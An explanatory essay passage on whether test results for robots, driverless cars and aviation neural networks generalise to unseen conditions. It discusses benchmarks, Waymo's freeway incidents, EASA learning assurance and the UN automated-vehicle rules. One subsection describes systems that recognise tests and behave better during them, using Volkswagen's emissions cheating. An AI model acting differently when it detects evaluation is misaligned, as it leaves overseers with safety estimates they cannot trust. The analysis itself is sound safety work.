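*Vision-language-action models* are neural networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Many score above 90% on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed one aspect of those tasks at a time. *VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models on matched familiar and unfamiliar tasks, and *X2Real* (2026) made a similar comparison for four robot control programs.

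| Study and model | Change | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fei and colleagues, π₀ | Arm's starting position | 94.2% | 6.6% |
| Fei and colleagues, π₀ | Camera viewpoint | 94.2% | 15.8% |
| Fei and colleagues, π₀ | Rewritten instructions | 94.2% | 61.0% |
| Fei and colleagues, π₀ | Object layout | 94.2% | 70.4% |
| Xiao and colleagues, average of 12 models | Unfamiliar versions of tasks | 32.9% | 7.2% |
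| *X2Real*, its developers' own model | Unfamiliar conditions | 53.9% | 34.3% |

Fei and colleagues found that several models, including π₀, lost little performance when extra objects appeared but much more when the target object moved. They concluded that the models had learned where objects usually were instead of how to identify them. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) similarly attributes scores above 90% largely to memorisation.

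The models in Xiao and colleagues' tests did particularly badly on new combinations. On unfamiliar tasks that required several abilities together, they averaged 2.8%, and nine of the 12 models scored zero. The average robustness score also fell from 16.5 to 2.9 when the researchers changed three types of condition instead of one.

Scores from different benchmarks can be hard to compare, because one benchmark's tasks may be harder than another's. One model had a reported success rate of 99.1% on LIBERO but scored 8.0% on VLA-GAUGE, where even familiar tasks were difficult. The matched comparisons are better evidence of the effect of unfamiliar conditions.

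Real robots have also struggled in unfamiliar places. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices and factories. It tested five vision-language-action models and three general-purpose language models without task-specific training. No system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any of the six task categories. Task difficulty partly explains these low rates, since success was 30.7% on the easier tasks and 0.4% on the hardest.

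### Waymo and freeway construction zones

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Its staff expected freeways to pose different problems from city streets. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana as saying that on freeways "the edge cases are different". An engineering director mentioned construction and police activity in particular.

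Both caused trouble the following year:

- **April:** Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in the Phoenix area, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April.
- **May:** On 18 May, seven cars drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo paused its freeway rides that month.
- **June:** Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles to correct the software, as The Washington Times (2026) reported.
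- **July:** Waymo's cars returned to freeways, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.
- **5 November:** Three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California.
- **6 November:** A car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco.
- **11 November:** California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in every market.

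Waymo said that the incidents on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions. Its low crash rate on city streets was poor evidence of how safely its cars would handle freeway closures, because the data included few freeway miles and a car can endanger road workers without crashing.

The recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), gives two causes for the earlier incidents. The software could fail to recognise a construction zone, or it could give too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second is a fault in decision-making, so better recognition of cones and signs would not necessarily correct it.

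By November, freeway construction zones were a known category. Waymo had at least 13 incidents to study and had changed its software, but the department said the latest incursions came despite those corrections, CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports. Whatever evidence supported the return to freeways in July did not ensure correct behaviour at the Burlingame closure. The category "freeway construction zone" can include many different arrangements of signs, cones, lanes and workers.

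The incidents alone do not give a failure rate, because that would also require the number of closures the cars handled correctly. They also do not count as independent failures, because all 13 spring incidents occurred on three days.

### Systems that behave differently in tests

A system may also respond to signs that it is being tested. Volkswagen deliberately built this behaviour into diesel cars sold in the United States from 2009 to 2015. The cars' software recognised official emissions tests and fully activated the pollution controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

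A system that behaves differently when it recognises a test breaks exchangeability, because its runs in use differ systematically from its test runs even when the road, weather and traffic are the same. Suppose a system fails in 10% of ordinary runs, recognises 90% of tests and never fails in a test it recognises. Its measured failure rate will be 1%. Running more tests of the same kind will make that estimate more precise but won't bring it closer to 10%.

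The total variation distance, *d*, measures how much the system's observations in testing differ from those in use. If a run is equally likely to come from either setting, the best possible method of guessing which one has an accuracy of (1 + *d*)/2. If the system can guess correctly 90% of the time, *d* is therefore at least 0.8. The shift bound is then at least 80%, which is useless as a safety guarantee.

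Learned systems can depend on the features of a test without anyone intending it. When Fei and colleagues removed the written instructions from one group of LIBERO tasks, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate barely changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the models often carried out the original task. Familiar scenes were enough to trigger memorised movements, so the original test scores greatly overstated how well the models followed instructions. These experiments do not show that the models knew they were in a test or tried to deceive anyone.

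Testers can reduce the problem by removing clues that distinguish tests from use, for example by running unannounced trials during normal service. They can also compare the system's behaviour in both settings. If it brakes earlier or drives more slowly in tests than on similar ordinary journeys, the test results may not carry over. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because the testers may have compared the wrong features.

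### How much carries over in practice

Developers can reasonably reply that real environments have much in common, and that broad training lets systems make use of this. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π₀.₇*, tested Physical Intelligence's general-purpose robot model in four kitchens and two bedrooms absent from its training data. Across 14 scenarios, each with a sequence of three to six instructions, it performed much better than the company's two previous models. It also folded shirts using a type of robot for which the company had collected no folding data, making about as much progress as experienced human operators did on their first attempts with that robot.

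This is good evidence that skills can transfer to new rooms and machines, but weaker evidence about new kinds of environment, because the training data included many other homes and folding by other robots. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that such broad training data makes it difficult to quantify how new the test instructions are.

In 901 of Nguyen and colleagues' comparisons, a general-purpose language model and a specialised robot model attempted the same task. The language model made more progress in 394, the robot model made more in 265, and they tied in 242. On average, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the robot models, while Grok 4.7 did worse. Knowledge from outside robotics can therefore help a robot in an unfamiliar place, although few attempts completed the task.

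More varied robot data also help. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* found that the benefit of extra training environments followed a power law, in which each doubling has a predictable effect. Xiao and colleagues gave π₀.₅ extra training aimed at its weaknesses, and its score on held-out scenarios rose by 72.4 points. But developers can target only the weaknesses they have found.

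The evidence for large-scale pretraining by itself is less clear. In *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026), changes in appearance reduced the success rate of π₀.₅ by about 8 percentage points on one-armed tasks, compared with 29 for a smaller model without pretraining. However, π₀.₅ started with a lower success rate (21.2% compared with 29.2%), so its rate had less room to fall. On two-armed tasks, moving the objects to random starting positions reduced the success of π₀.₅ more than that of the smaller model.

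Structural knowledge can carry over more predictably. Engineers can use the laws of motion to calculate a car's stopping distance whether or not the obstacle ahead is familiar, provided that the brakes and road grip are as assumed. Sensor design can help too. Fei and colleagues changed the external camera's viewpoint for two versions of OpenVLA-OFT. The version with an additional camera on the robot's wrist succeeded 59.7% of the time, and the version without one succeeded 16.8% of the time. The wrist camera moves with the arm, so its view of the gripper stays much the same wherever the external camera is.

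Developers can collect data in the new environment when what a model has already learned is not enough. Nguyen and colleagues trained robot models on 100 demonstrations of each task, collected at the test site. The best models averaged 84% success on one type of robot arm and 93.6% on a two-armed robot. Success was 13% in the tests without extra training, but those tests used different tasks, so the difference does not directly measure what the demonstrations added. No model completed any of the five tasks on a humanoid robot, even after the same number of demonstrations.

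## How regulators and safety cases use the inference

Regulators have to decide whether to allow a system into service before anyone has tested it in every condition it will meet. Developers often support their application with a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is acceptably safe in a stated domain. The evidence can include failure bounds, simulations, coverage figures, proofs and monitors. In the safety case, developers must also justify extending results from tested scenarios to untested ones.

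### A short safety case

Suppose a university wants to run a driverless shuttle on its campus in daylight. A much simplified safety case might read:

1. The shuttle is acceptably safe if it fails to give way at no more than 0.2% of pedestrian crossings.
2. It gave way at all 3,000 crossings in the tests.
3. With 95% confidence, it therefore fails at no more than 0.1% of crossings from the same source.
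4. Crossings in service come from the same source as those in the tests.
5. A light sensor ends the service before dusk, so the shuttle stays within its stated domain.
6. The shuttle is therefore acceptably safe on this campus in daylight.

A reviewer can check step 2 against the test records and step 3 by arithmetic, but cannot use either to establish step 4, which extends the inference to untested crossings. If all the pedestrians in the tests were adults, but 2% of crossings in service involve children and the shuttle fails at 10% of those, the overall failure rate could be almost 0.3%. The claim would then be false even though steps 2 and 3 were correct.

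### Learning assurance in aviation

EASA, the European aviation regulator, has been working on this inference since 2019. Aviation Today (2021) quotes EASA as saying that the main challenge is guaranteeing that training on sampled data will generalise adequately to unseen operational data. EASA calls its approach *learning assurance*.

The approach grew out of two joint studies with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight control software. The first examined a neural network that guides landings by camera, and the second examined one that detects other aircraft. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, summarise the process that the studies proposed:

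1. Engineers turn the requirements for the whole system into requirements for the network and its data.
2. They collect and label the data, then divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. They train several versions of the network and use the validation set to choose one.
4. They run that version on the test set to estimate its performance on unseen data.
5. They install the network on the aircraft's computer and check that its performance has not changed.
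6. In a separate check, they confirm that the data met the requirements and that the team used them correctly.

Step 5 is necessary because engineers often simplify a network to fit the aircraft's hardware, which can change its output. Cima and colleagues also consider it essential to monitor whether operational inputs fit the distribution identified during development. Without this monitoring, the test results provide no guarantee about unseen data.

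In its 2024 concept paper, EASA asks developers to show that their data are complete and representative. Completeness concerns coverage of the operating conditions, while representativeness means that the data are independent samples from the right distribution. EASA also asks for a *generalisation bound*, a limit on the gap between a network's error in development and its expected error in operation. The bound has the form

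Pr(gap < *ε*) > 1 − *δ*,

where *ε* is the largest acceptable gap and *δ* is the allowed chance of exceeding it. One classical result gives

gap < √{[*d* ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/*δ*)] / *n*}.

Here *n* is the number of training examples and *d* is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that networks of this design could divide into two classes in every possible way. With a million examples and *δ* = 0.05, the bound is about 9 percentage points if *d* is 1,000, but 83 points if *d* is a million. Reducing the 83-point bound to 1 point would take about 124 billion examples.

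EASA acknowledges that bounds for large networks are often too loose to be useful without an unreasonable amount of training data. For now, it suggests calculating a bound from a large separate test set. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 15,000 independent test examples give a margin of 1 percentage point at 95% confidence, whatever the size of the network. But these examples must still come from the same distribution as the inputs the aircraft will meet.

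### What MLEAP found

EASA commissioned a two-year project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find practical ways of meeting these requirements. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out. They studied three applications:

| Application | Task | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control speech | Transcribe spoken instructions despite noise and different accents | 10% word error rate |
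| Aircraft inspection | Find dents and lightning damage | 95% accuracy |
| ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones | Reproduce a large table of recommended manoeuvres | Complete match with the table |

Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues report in *MLEAP* (2024) that the bounds were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. They also warn that some measures used in such bounds are negatively correlated with generalisation, so a network with a better score may perform worse on new data. They recommend adding other evidence, including statistical tests, simulations, conformal prediction and analysis of individual errors.

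Galibert and colleagues also ask how the errors of a system with 95% accuracy are distributed, since an inspection system that accurate might still miss all the lightning damage on one part of the wing.

The project found the data harder to assess. None of the tools it tested measured completeness or representativeness directly, and all required expert judgement. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the full project report, explains that an objective measure would require knowing the exact extent and distribution of what the system will encounter.

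The report also identifies a conflict between the two properties. Developers have to include extra examples of rare cases for the network to learn them, but the dataset then no longer reflects how often those cases occur. If they also add extra rare cases to the test set, they must weight the results, as in importance sampling, to estimate the average error in service.

### Defining the domain of a learned component

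EASA distinguishes the operational domain of a whole system from the operational design domain of its learned component. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for deriving the component's domain from the system's. The team, at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), applied the method to PYCASX, an experimental program that advises pilots how to avoid other aircraft.

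PYCASX operates between 10,000 and 66,000 feet, but its vertical network uses only the difference in altitude between two aircraft. Each aircraft can climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet per minute, and the network covers encounters up to 60 seconds ahead, so the relevant difference ranges from −10,000 to 10,000 feet. A dataset could include every altitude in the system's domain and still contain too few large differences for the network.

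Each row of the researchers' table gives a condition, its range and whether the domain includes or excludes it. For the learned component, they add the data's source and distribution, because a generalisation bound assumes that development and operational data share a distribution. Their domain for the horizontal network has 16 attributes, compared with six in MLEAP's version for the same task. MLEAP's version did not specify the aircraft type, so it did not exclude helicopters.

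The new framework fully met eight of the 11 EASA requirements the researchers checked and partly met the other three. The distribution column is blank for every condition that varies, because they had not yet collected the final data. The researchers also assumed that pilots react immediately and that satellite positions contain no error. The table cannot express a rule such as a lower speed limit under particular flight rules, so it may include combinations of conditions that would never occur.

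### Aviation rules in 2026

The 2024 concept paper covers systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. It does not cover systems that continue to learn in operation or what EASA calls "advanced automation", in which a system may act with little or no human intervention. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third version that covers advanced automation and reinforcement learning, with comments due by 12 August.

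The binding rules are at an earlier stage. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025, partly in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the public comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not responded to the comments in September. The proposal covers only assistance and human–machine cooperation. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

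The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are preparing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for developing and certifying aircraft systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish in June 2026, while EUROCAE's project page gives a target of 31 December 2026. In February 2026, Werner and colleagues still expected the standard to appear that year.

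### Approval of automated vehicles

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The first text, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. The second, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is for countries that write the requirements into their own national rules, whatever their approval system.

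The law firm Bennett Jones' summary, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, says that an automated vehicle must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Kalra and Paddock calculated that test driving alone cannot show before release that a vehicle meets this standard for fatal crashes. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft global regulation relied on a safety case instead of a single performance threshold.

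GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists the main types of evidence:

- Manufacturers test the vehicle in simulation, on tracks and on real roads.
- They operate a safety management system, which is a set of company procedures for finding and controlling risks.
- They present a safety case showing that the vehicle can perform the whole driving task safely.
- They monitor vehicles in service and report safety problems.

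UN News (2026) adds that the safety management system must be audited, that test environments, including simulators, must meet credibility criteria, and that the ISO standard for simulators can help manufacturers meet those criteria.

Scenario tests provide results for chosen situations. An audit can examine how the manufacturer chose those situations and what it did about failures, although a good process can still miss an important condition. Of the three types of evidence, only in-service reports sample actual use directly. They show whether the inference to unseen situations was correct, but only after the public has been exposed to the risk.

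The European Union already had a similar system under Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which combines traffic scenarios, physical tests, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and in-service reporting. As adopted in 2022, the regulation covered vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, travel a predefined route between hubs or park themselves in a predefined facility.

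### Widening the domain in steps

Limiting approval to a specific domain makes it easier to justify inferring performance in use from test results. On a fixed route, developers can survey every junction and measure how often pedestrians cross, which they cannot do for every road in a country.

Widening the domain gradually also limits how much an uncertain new condition can contribute to the overall failure rate. Suppose the university wants to extend its shuttle service into dusk while keeping the 0.2% limit. If 10% of crossings will be at dusk and the daylight bound remains 0.1%, the failure rate at dusk can be as high as 1.1%. About 270 failure-free test crossings at dusk would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than that. If half of all crossings were at dusk, the rate there would have to be 0.3% or lower, and showing that would take about 1,000 failure-free crossings.

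The smaller requirement results from averaging, and it allows pedestrians at dusk to face a risk 11 times the daylight bound. A regulator who wanted the same protection for them would require about 3,000 clean crossings at dusk, however rare they are. In either case, a monitored trial with few dusk journeys would let the university collect data before expanding the service.

A new territory requires a new description of the domain, data from local conditions and evidence that the earlier results still apply. Regulators can also narrow a domain, as California did when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways.

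When the software changes, developers have to work out which parts of the safety case depended on the old version. MLEAP recommends repeating the earlier evaluations when changes to the whole system alter the requirements for the network. EASA warns that developers who change a network after seeing its test results may need a new independent test set. If every monthly update required 15,000 new examples, developers would need 180,000 a year.

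The UN rules forbid relying on software that modifies itself through real-time learning. Such software could differ from the tested version even if its manufacturer had not released an update.

### Weak inferences in long arguments

Critics object that a large amount of sound evidence in a safety case can obscure a weak inference. In the shuttle example, the safety case might contain hundreds of pages on the test crossings but only one sentence asserting that they resemble crossings in service. The developer also usually writes the argument and has an interest in a favourable conclusion.

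In 2006, a Nimrod, a conventional British patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave found serious errors in the Nimrod's safety case and concluded that those involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because the type had flown successfully for 30 years. That record could not show that the aircraft's fire hazards were under control.

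Supporters of safety cases reply that a written argument at least gives outsiders something specific to challenge. An independent reviewer of the shuttle's case could ask who took part in the tests and discover that no children did. EASA also advises developers to avoid confirmation bias by setting requirements for their methods of checking representativeness before using them. But independent review can fail. The Nimrod review also criticised the company that was the independent adviser on the safety case.

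EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask how a developer will detect changes in data, declining performance and unexpected behaviour after release. Stefano Ammirati of the FIA, the international motoring federation, considers the UN rules on automated driving the start of an evolving framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology (FIA, *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*).

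Updates correct common faults sooner than rare ones. If the shuttle's problem with children causes a failure at 0.2% of all crossings, it has about an 86% chance of appearing within the first 1,000. But monitoring can reveal the problem only after the shuttle has failed to give way to a child.
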